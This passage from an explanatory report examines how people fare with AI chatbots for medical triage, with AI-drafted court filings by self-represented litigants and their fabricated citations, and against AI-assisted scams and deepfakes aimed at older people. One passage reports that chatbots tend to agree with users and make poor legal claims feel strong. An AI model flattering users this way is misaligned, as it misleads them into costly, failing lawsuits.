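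The chatbot's next reply was blank. The user then asked whether to see a GP, and the chatbot replied that this was always a good idea for "persistent or severe" pain. The user had already called the pain bad, so this answer left them to decide for themselves whether they needed a GP. They said they would go, but they had been given only harmless explanations for the pain.

Amelung and colleagues had two experts rate twelve of the longest conversations, using a method designed for judging how medical school applicants talk to patients. This conversation was one of the few to get a clearly positive rating for sensitivity. The chatbots were generally polite but took poor medical histories, rarely asking the targeted questions a doctor would use to find out how serious a symptom was. Because the experts rated only twelve unusually long conversations, their ratings cannot show how common this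 was across the trial.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, but seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later. Patients also cannot be expected to know which symptoms matter, so the newspaper article is too harsh when it attributes about half the mistakes to user error on the basis of those 16 transcripts.

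The models also made mistakes. Two people with the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o told one to go to the emergency department and the other to rest in a dark room. Only the person sent to the emergency department had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important clue. But the other symptoms can mean meningitis even without that clue, so the advice to rest was dangerous. Another model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

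Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the user often failed to pick it. This table tracks the right answer through the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one to the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, 69% of users saw a relevant condition in the conversation, but at most 34.5% named one in their final answer, so at least half of those who saw one left it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. 34% of these suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in users' final answers, so users were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

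A rough calculation shows that failing to recognise relevant suggestions hurt users' results more than describing the case poorly. If every user had described the case well enough for the chatbot to mention a relevant condition 95% of the time, but users had still kept only half of these suggestions, about 48% would have named a relevant condition. That is roughly the highest the control group's rate can have been. If users had instead recognised every relevant condition their chatbot actually mentioned, 69% would have named one. In practice the two failures are connected, since a fuller description might also lead to a shorter and clearer list of suggestions.

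Some users hindered themselves by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One trusted the answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident". Others were more skilful. One held back some information and used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Another, with symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected a misunderstanding and reached the right conclusion. These cases suggest that knowing how to question a chatbot can help, but they are too few to show how much.

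### Why knowledge tests do not predict this

Developers often measure a chatbot's medical ability with exam questions, which clearly state all the relevant facts and usually ask for one answer from a short list. Such a test doesn't require anyone to decide which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to believe, the two steps where the conversations failed.

Bean and colleagues compared the trial's results with the models' scores on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on the exam questions than its users did at naming a condition. In several, the model scored over 80% while its users scored below 20%.

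The researchers also replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the rates for real people. Scenarios in which simulated patients often named a relevant condition were no more likely to be ones in which real people did. The likely reason is that a language model cannot really set aside its medical knowledge, so even when it plays an ignorant patient, it may mention the right symptoms and recognise a good suggestion.

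More medical knowledge would also have done little to help the models name conditions, since they already did so correctly about 95% of the time. It could have helped them more in choosing what action to recommend, where they were right in only 56% of cases.

### Whether less skilled users did worse

The trial's main results describe a broad sample of British adults, so they do not show whether less educated or less digitally skilled people did worse. Before the task, participants reported their education, fluency in English, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with chatbots. Bean and colleagues tested whether these factors could have distorted their results, but they put those tests in a supplement and draw no conclusion from them in the article.

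To support such a claim, researchers would have to show that switching from ordinary sources to a chatbot helps educated people more, or hurts them less, than it does everyone else. Educated people might also do better with a search engine, so a link between education and correct answers would not show that the chatbot created the difference.

The trial was too small to detect a modest difference of this kind. If half the participants were highly educated and every answer counted as independent, the chatbots' effect would have to differ by about 13 percentage points between the two halves for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A null result would therefore not rule out a gap large enough to matter to patients.

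Xu and colleagues found that chatbots gave less complete answers to medical questions in the loose wording of someone with low health literacy, so there is reason to expect a gap. However, the participants in the Oxford trial all worked from a written description of their symptoms, which may have reduced differences in how well they could express themselves. Real patients have to describe their pain without that help, although they can feel where it is.

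### Chatbots that ask more questions

OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o used in the trial. The New York Times article reports company data showing that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That should help when a user leaves something out, if the question is good and the user notices it. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots that advise patients on how urgently they need care, a user writes only that they feel dizzy, and the chatbot puts its most important question at the end of a long reply, where the user may miss it.

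The best evidence that a chatbot's questions help comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The study ran from June 2025 to April 2026, and participants described their own symptoms rather than those in a scenario. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked further questions and were about 28% more accurate on average. An answer was accurate if the AI's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a health professional.

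The exact method of questioning mattered less. Versions that worked through standard medical questions were right 77.5% of the time, and versions that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who read the same conversations wrote less accurate lists of likely diagnoses than the AI did.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can get more of the necessary information from ordinary people, but not that they make better decisions, because Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list of five diagnoses rather than what the user concluded from it. Their study also had no group without AI. A user who receives a list with the right diagnosis in fourth place still has to choose, and the Oxford participants lost the most at that step.

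*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) studied 5,960 American adults who were offered a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment, in either a basic version or one of two that followed a structured series of steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe as the basic ones. Users of the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, though this doesn't show that their understanding was correct. Preparing for an appointment is a safer use of a chatbot than deciding whether to make one, since a doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

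It therefore remains unclear whether the gap between the answers a chatbot can give and the conclusions its users reach has shrunk. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and they are clearly better at reaching a diagnosis when they ask questions. To measure the gap again, researchers would have to give one group a current chatbot, let another use its usual sources, and compare the two groups' decisions.

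### Who asks a chatbot because a doctor is out of reach

Many people already use chatbots to help decide whether to seek medical care, the decision that the Oxford trial studied. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026. It found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem. Wanting a quick answer was the most common major reason, given by 65% of users, but some had trouble getting care at all.

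| People who used AI for health | Could not afford to see a provider | Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 18% |
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 38% |
| Ages 50 and over | 12% | 6% |
| Household income under $40,000 | 32% | about 25% |

These are shares of AI users who called the problem a major reason. The 19% who could not afford care amount to about 6% of all American adults. The figures for particular groups are rough, because only 458 people in the survey had used AI for health. A Gallup study that PBS reported found that about 3 in 10 did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, but that group can include people who could afford one.

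Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that people with higher incomes and more education turn to AI for health information more often. But poorer users are more likely to turn to it because they cannot see a doctor. If the chatbot is wrong, they are less likely to have a professional who will catch the mistake, however well they understand AI. Advice to see a GP is also much less useful to an American who came to the chatbot because of the cost of seeing a doctor than to a British patient, who can see a GP free of charge.

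According to KFF, 58% of people who used AI for a physical health question later saw a doctor or other provider. Young adults were less likely to do so. About 36% of people under 30 had used AI this way, and 21% of the age group had done so without following up, so nearly six in ten of the young users never saw a provider about it. Many of them may have had minor complaints that didn't need a doctor.

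Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that they got good advice. In KFF's survey, 92% of those who asked about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) similarly reports that nearly all users found the information helpful. In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though they named fewer relevant conditions.

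The harm a chatbot does to someone without a doctor depends on what they would have done otherwise. The Oxford results suggest they would have chosen the right action about as often if they had searched the web instead. But a falsely reassuring answer could delay the diagnosis of someone who would otherwise have paid for an appointment. KFF asked people why they used AI, but not what they would have done without it.

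## Court filings by people without a lawyer

People who cannot afford a lawyer also turn to chatbots, as some do when they cannot see a doctor. Self-represented litigants (called pro se litigants in the US) can ask a chatbot to explain the rules, find earlier decisions and write the whole complaint. Unlike patients, they then submit the result to a judge and an opponent, who may check it and whose reactions go on the public record.

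Legal arguments rely on earlier decisions, cited in a rigid format: the names of the parties, a volume and page number, a court and a year. A language model can produce a citation in this format for a case that doesn't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such material, describes a Hawaii lawyer who cited "Greenspan v. Greenspan". No Hawaii case has that name, but the volume and page numbers led to other, real cases. An invented case may also suit the argument better than real ones. In another entry, a Mississippi court grew suspicious of a self-represented woman's brief because some of its cases were unusually on point.

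*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists four kinds of mistake and the check that catches each. The table's last column adds what each check requires of someone without a lawyer.

| Mistake | What catches it | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation | Internet access and a free website |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the decision | Time, and the ability to follow a judgment |
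| Another court has overturned the decision | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a case | Usually a paid subscription |
| The argument gives up a point it could have won | A lawyer who knows the case | A lawyer |

CourtListener, a free website run by the US non-profit Free Law Project, looks up one citation at a time, so a brief with twenty citations takes twenty searches. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) mentions a litigant who pleaded that, without a lawyer, he had no access to specialised legal resources. That is a fair excuse for relying on an overturned decision but a weaker one for citing a case that never existed. Avoiding the second mistake mainly requires knowing that chatbots invent cases and that a free tool can expose them.

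The other three mistakes in the table mostly require some legal knowledge to catch, and they may persist longer than invented cases as models improve. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

### What a list of caught mistakes can show

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by late November 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database in October and counted 1,492 American entries. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%).

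These figures don't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material. For a case to enter the database, somebody must notice the problem, a judge must write about it, and Charlotin must find the decision. The database therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed and all AI-assisted filings without errors. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there have been. If the 885 American entries came from 10,000 such filings, courts would have caught invented material in about 9% of them, but if they came from a million, the rate would be about 0.09%.

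The trend is also hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right, but the count could also fall if judges stopped writing about fake citations or if the remaining errors were harder to spot.

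Whether 59% is a high share depends on the comparison. Self-represented litigants appear in about 17% of federal civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases), so by that measure they are heavily over-represented in the database. But the database also covers state courts. According to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025), 75% of the 20 million civil cases that Americans file each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Compared with that figure, 59% is not high, although many of those people are defendants who may never file a document.

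Citation errors by self-represented litigants may also be more likely to be caught. A company's lawyers have paid databases and a good reason to check an opponent's citations, whereas a tenant may never think to check those of a landlord's careless lawyer.

### Whether legal training protects

Lawyers know how to check a citation and have a professional duty to do so, but some are still caught submitting filings with AI errors. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, took 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, with court orders from June 2023 to October 2025, and looked up the size of the 129 firms and government offices involved. Half (65) were lawyers working alone and another 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, which together made up 90% of the total. Only 11 firms had more than 25 lawyers.

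This does not show that small firms are more careless, because most American law firms are small. Testing that would require knowing how many lawyers work in firms of each size and how much they use AI. Large firms may still have an advantage, since a junior colleague can check a brief before it is filed. Pfefferkorn thinks heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff are part of the problem.

Her cases suggest that lawyers need some understanding of AI as well as knowledge of the law. In many of them, the lawyer had not realised that the tools could be wrong. Paying for a specialist product did not always prevent errors. Of the 34 cases that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved Lexis's, both of which are made for lawyers. In a California case in the database, the lawyer pointed out that the maker of Lexis+ AI had advertised "hallucination-free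 legal citations".

Pfefferkorn's download also included 160 American cases with self-represented litigants, about 58% of the combined total. The self-represented share therefore hardly changed over the following year, while the number of cases grew several times over. If publicity about fake citations had led lawyers, but not the public, to check their citations, the lawyers' share should have fallen.

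Some people who represent themselves have legal training. In 2025, a former English solicitor representing himself cited at least 27 cases that the profession's regulator could not find. He denied using AI and blamed Google searches, but admitted that he had never read the judgments. The High Court threw out his appeal and ordered him to pay £24,727 in costs.

### More people in court

Fake citations are the most visible effect of AI on self-representation, but the rise in self-represented cases is probably a larger one. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those of prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases had a self-represented party. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a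 year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025.

The growth came from people who chose to sue: cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not decline, so there is little sign that people were dismissing their lawyers in large numbers. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. There was almost no increase in areas such as patents, where a good first document helps only a little.

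Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year, through a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the share it would flag among all complaints from early 2026 could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

Lawyers filed many of these complaints, so 18% is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* mistakenly describes the whole sample as filings by people without lawyers. The figure for self-represented litigants may be higher, because the archive that supplied the complaints contains relatively few of theirs. AI use may also be more common in state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study that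 found signs of AI writing in over a third of civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026.

None of this proves that AI caused the extra lawsuits. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts argues that people now use AI to write everything, so finding it in complaints does not show that it led people to file them. He and Georgetown Law point to household debt and to an earlier rise in self-representation around the 2008 recession. Georgetown Law adds that the federal government cut back consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves.

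The debt explanation fits the data poorly. People who fall behind on their bills usually enter court as defendants, yet the number of self-represented defendants fell. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived because of poverty also fell, from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it. The retreat from enforcement is a better rival explanation for 2025, but it cannot explain the rise in 2024. AI is probably an important cause, though nobody knows how many of the new cases it accounts for.

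AI does give some people more access to the courts. Law360 Pulse interviewed Nan Zhong, who approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities with the help of AI. He speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, but he partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits dismissed. He is also a software engineering manager at Google, so his experience shows what a skilled user can do more than what most litigants can expect.

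### What happens to the cases

Getting into court helps people less if their cases soon fail. Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases before and after the arrival of AI, counting only cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

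Shah and Levy conclude that outcomes have hardly changed, while Georgetown Law sees an improvement, with fewer losses and more settlements. Dismissals and losses together fell from about 79% to 76%, which may be a small improvement, depending on what the settlements were worth. Some defendants may pay to end a case that has become expensive to fight. One defence lawyer told Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, that self-represented opponents add about 10% to 15% to the cost of a typical employment claim because they file so many motions and demand larger settlements.

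More people can benefit even when the percentages are stable. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 by mid-2025, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. A person whose case fails loses time and, without a waiver, the $405 filing fee. Whether the extra settlements outweigh these losses depends on how much money the successful cases brought in, which is not in the court data.

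These averages cover everyone without a lawyer, whether or not they used AI. Cohen-Sasson tried to separate AI users from the rest. He examined 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and certain other federal cases, and flagged those that combined even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words typical of AI writing. He then compared flagged and unflagged complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, excluding those on standard court forms.

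| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| First appearance of this plaintiff in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, among cases that reached a judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional but failed sooner. The difference in win rates (about 3 in 47 judgments against 28 in 333) is not meaningful, but the higher dismissal rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI adds citations where a judge wants specific facts, that easier drafting leads people to file weaker cases, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which makes a poor claim feel strong. A lawyer who turned the same person away would have given them some warning that the claim was weak.

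Differences in when the cases were filed may also explain part of the gap. Cohen-Sasson could compare only cases that had already ended. AI-like complaints became more common over time, so the flagged cases are more recent on average, and a recent case that is already over must have ended quickly. Cases that end quickly are often dismissed. Shah and Levy reduced this problem by using the same 180-day window for every case.

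The flag is imprecise. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, and some who use AI well will have gone unflagged because they rewrote its text in their own words. The comparison may therefore reflect pasting in a chatbot's draft more than using AI with care. If so, skill could matter a good deal, but the court records don't show what these people knew.

The two studies are compatible. About 17.5% of the closed cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison were flagged. If AI raised the dismissal rate in flagged cases by the full 7.5 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only about 1.3 points, which Shah and Levy could easily have missed.

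### Warnings, fines and vexatious litigants

American courts read filings by self-represented people generously, and most judges seem to do the same when those filings contain fake citations. Many of the entries in Charlotin's database for people without lawyers end with a warning. In one Massachusetts case, the judge struck the faulty motion but let the plaintiff refile it. According to Strom, at least 24 self-represented Americans had been made to pay money by March 2026. The database already held 160 cases involving self-represented Americans five months earlier, so the share who paid was probably below 15%. Among the 587 American entries for lawyers, Vaquill found a dollar amount in 27%, with a median of $3,000, and professional discipline in 116.

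An Oklahoma case shows how lenient courts can be. A substitute teacher and wrestling coach suing over the loss of his job filed an AI-assisted motion that cited fictitious cases. The school district's lawyers asked for $7,000 to cover their time. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge fined him $500 and that his case continued towards trial. Before the fine, he had completed a $1,800 course on hallucination and ethical AI.

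As of March 2026, the largest American award in the database against a self-represented litigant was more than $66,000 in legal fees. The opposing side had asked for more than $210,000. The litigant had sued the organisations that manage internet addresses, claiming a right to names such as "a.com". Strom reports that the man kept citing fake cases after apologising for earlier ones, filed duplicate motions, and said he was training five other people to bring similar suits with AI. The judge called his conduct bad-faith litigation.

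Litigants can lose their claims over AI errors, which may hurt them more than a fine. The Mississippi court dismissed the woman's federal claims against a police officer, partly as a penalty for citing invented cases. Clients can also lose their claims because of a lawyer's mistake. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Oregon case in which the court imposed a $15,500 penalty and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Hiring a lawyer therefore does not remove the risk of AI errors, and the client may not know that anyone used AI.

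When a judge gives a warning instead of a fine, this reduces L, the loss from an uncaught error in the expected-loss formula, for people who may know very little about AI. This protection weakens with each repetition. A person who cites a fake case once may not have known that chatbots invent them, but they can't claim this after a judge has warned them.

Charlotin told Strom that fake citations are often only one of many reasons for a sanction, and that "many of these pro se litigants are also vexatious litigants", people who persistently bring baseless cases or motions. A lack of AI literacy is not the main problem in their cases. Someone determined to flood a court with motions would do more damage if they understood AI better, because their citations would be real and their motions harder to dismiss.

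In Cohen-Sasson's data, nearly four in five of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared there before, although some may have sued elsewhere. This suggests that persistent litigants are not typical of those who draft with AI. Newcomers with weak claims can lose without citing anything false, and they would then never appear in Charlotin's database.

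## Exposure without using AI through scams, fake media and automated decisions

About three-quarters of Americans over 65 do not use chatbots, but they can still lose money to criminals who use AI to write emails or imitate a relative's voice. A school or government office may also use software that misjudges someone's essay or application. The person harmed did not choose the tool and often does not know it exists, so skill in using AI offers little direct protection. Knowing what AI can do might still help people doubt a message or challenge a decision.

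### How often people lose money and how much

Older people in the United States report losing money to fraud less often than younger adults, although they are the usual example of fraud victims. In its annual report to Congress, the FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency, adjusted for the size of each age group and found that people aged 60 and over reported losses at a lower rate in 2024 than people aged 18 to 59. About 74% of the fraud reports from older people mentioned no loss. In earlier FTC data, from 2021, the younger group was 34% more likely to report losing money.

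When older people do lose money, they tend to lose more than younger people. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, the median reported loss in 2024 was about $417 for people in their twenties and $1,000 for people in their seventies. For those aged 80 and over, the FTC put it at $1,650.

Most of the money reported lost comes from a small share of very large losses. In *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), Inland News Today cites FTC figures showing that 6,769 older people each lost $100,000 or more in 2025. They were 6% of the older people who reported a loss but accounted for 70% of the $3 billion. That works out to an average of about $310,000 each, compared with roughly $8,500 for the others who reported a loss.

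The FBI separately runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose data the FTC left out of most of its 2024 figures for older people. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives complaints and losses by age. The last column of the table divides losses by complaints, including complaints from people who lost nothing.

| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
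| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People over 60 filed about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, which is close to their share of the US population, but they reported 46% of the losses. Their complaints rose 37% in a year and their losses rose 59%.

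Losses rise with age even within a single type of scam. In complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, people in their twenties reported an average loss of about $25,000, people in their forties $86,000 and people over 60 $202,000. Different age groups also encounter different scams, which could explain some of the overall rise in losses with age.

All these figures come from people who chose to report. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud cost older Americans between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The estimate depends heavily on whether people with very large losses report more often than others, which nobody knows.

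### What the figures can attribute to AI

In 2025 the FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as related to AI, or 2.2% of all complaints. These involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It would cover a complaint about a worthless "AI trading platform" even if the criminals used no AI, but miss one from someone who wired money without suspecting that the voice asking for it was cloned.

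Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, compared with more than $8 billion for investment fraud as a whole. The FBI concludes from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if most of these scams involved no AI.

People over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but 20% of all complaints. Perhaps criminals use AI against them less, or they are less likely to recognise and mention it. The count depends partly on victims' AI literacy, much as the British survey of internet harms included only harms that people had noticed. When older people mentioned AI, they reported an average loss of about $112,000, almost three times the average for all complaints from their age group.

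Voice cloning accounts for very little of the recorded losses. The FBI attributes just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total, to scams in which a caller poses as a loved one in distress. Dollar losses are also a poor measure of some other harms, such as the serious damage that threats of exposure can do to people who never pay. Extortion was the second most common type of crime listed among AI-related complaints, after investment fraud, with 1,764 cases, but it accounted for under $3 million.

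AI has probably increased the volume of scams, as Inland News Today says, but reported losses were already growing fast before AI tools became widely available. FTC figures for all ages show that losses rose by almost half, from more than $6 billion in 2021 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. Growth then averaged about 21% a year until 2025, when losses reached $15.9 billion. The rising total is therefore not evidence that AI increased losses, although it may have done so, since growth might have slowed further without it.

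### AI-written messages sent to volunteers

In an experiment, researchers can be sure that AI wrote a message, which they usually cannot establish from complaint data. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of behaviour and email. Each received one to three messages with a link to a page that explained the study.

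Twelve people (11%) clicked at least once. With so few participants, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The study had no younger group and no emails written by people, so it cannot show that older people are more vulnerable or that AI makes scams more effective. Several more things must also happen after a click before anyone loses anything. However, the 11% may be lower than the usual rate for older people, because people who know they are in a study of email may be more careful than usual, and members of a computer club are probably more skilled than most people their age.

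One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but that his bank had prevented the loss by declining the transaction.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier experiment not specific to older people, did compare AI with human writers. In it, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in an AI-written email, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% in the control group. AI could therefore give an unskilled fraudster the same results as a skilled one, and cheaply, so advice to look for bad spelling is out of date.

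Studies of fraudulent text messages have compared age groups, although not for AI-written messages. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review, describes one study in which age made little difference to how well people told real messages from fake ones. In another, which sent people simulated scam texts, about 25% of those over 45 responded, compared with 10% to 12% of those aged 25 to 44. The review suggests that older people respond more because they feel more comfortable with genuine messages, but this is only a reasonable guess, because the two studies tested different groups of people. If both results hold up, teaching older people to recognise fakes would not address the difference, which may depend more on habits such as answering messages promptly than on the ability to spot a fake in a test.

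### Cloned voices, faces and videos

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked listeners whether a voice clone and a real recording came from the same person, and about 80% of the time they said yes. Listeners also judged whether a voice was real or artificial. They correctly identified AI voices about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

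These listeners did not know the speakers, and a mother might do better with her own son's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also used unfamiliar voices, notes that people have a detailed and robust memory of how partners and close friends sound. It suggests that a clone that fools a stranger might not fool someone who knows the speaker. However, unlike participants in an experiment, a parent who gets a call about an accident is frightened and does not expect a fake.

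Results for pictures and video are about as poor. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, by Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, tested 1,276 people on images, audio and video, and average accuracy was close to 50%. Older participants did worse than younger ones, but people who knew more about synthetic media did no better than the rest. In a 2025 Microsoft study by Roca and colleagues, about 12,500 players of an online quiz judged images correctly 62% of the time. They had chosen to play, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

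An average near 50% also limits how much education or AI literacy can have helped. If half of a group scored 65% because they were better educated, the other half would have to score 35%, well below chance, to keep the average at 50%. This is possible because a convincing fake can fool people systematically, but small differences are more likely.

Even super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to remember faces, do not reliably spot AI-generated ones. Gray and colleagues (2025) found that, before any training, super-recognisers identified 41% of AI-generated faces as fake, compared with 31% for people with ordinary ability. Both groups would have caught more fakes by guessing, because the AI-generated faces tended to look more real to them than photographs did.

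AI literacy can still protect people who cannot tell fake media from real. Someone who knows that voices are easy to copy can hang up on a caller who sounds like a relative and call that relative on a known number. This works however good the clone is, because it does not rely on the voice. A person who knows that banks never ask customers to move money for safekeeping can refuse such a request without wondering whether the caller is human. This is knowledge of banks and fraud more than of AI, and it was useful long before voice cloning.

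### Why losses differ more than detection

If people of all ages are about equally bad at detecting good fakes, differences in detection can explain little of an eightfold difference in losses from the same type of scam. Differences in savings are the most obvious alternative explanation. Novak (2026) notes in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that baby boomers, aged roughly 62 to 80, hold about 51% of US wealth, compared with 11% for millennials. Many impersonation scams begin with a false warning that an account is in danger, and the FTC says victims' losses are "often limited only by their available funds".

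A total in dollars also gives most weight to people who had a lot of money, because nobody can steal $100,000 from a person with $2,000. The agencies' figures by age do not show what share of their savings victims lost, so we cannot use them to tell whether poorer people suffer more from fraud.

The scams people encounter vary with age in ways that savings cannot explain. Adjusting for population, the FTC found that people over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report a loss to a technical support scam in 2024, and 39% more likely to report one to a romance scam. They were less likely to report losses to online shopping, job and investment scams, but investment scams still cost them the most. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that their losses to investment scams rose 42% to $1.06 billion in 2025. Young adults are more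 often victims of other crimes, such as sexual extortion. People in their twenties made over 22,000 reports of it to the FBI in 2025, compared with about 6,100 from people over 60.

These differences probably come partly from deliberate targeting and partly from where people spend their time. People aged 80 and over reported by far their largest losses from scams that began with a phone call, while older people as a whole reported their largest losses from scams that began on social media. Limited technical skill may also make people more vulnerable to technical support scams, since a fake virus warning is more convincing to someone who does not know what a real one looks like.

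Isolation could also add to the harm, because a friend or relative may notice a scam that the victim does not. The evidence for this is indirect. In 2024, someone other than the victim filed about 16% of the reports that the FTC received directly about victims aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Relatives may become involved mainly when the loss is large. People with no one close to them are less likely to appear in these figures, so the reports do not measure how much isolation adds to the harm.

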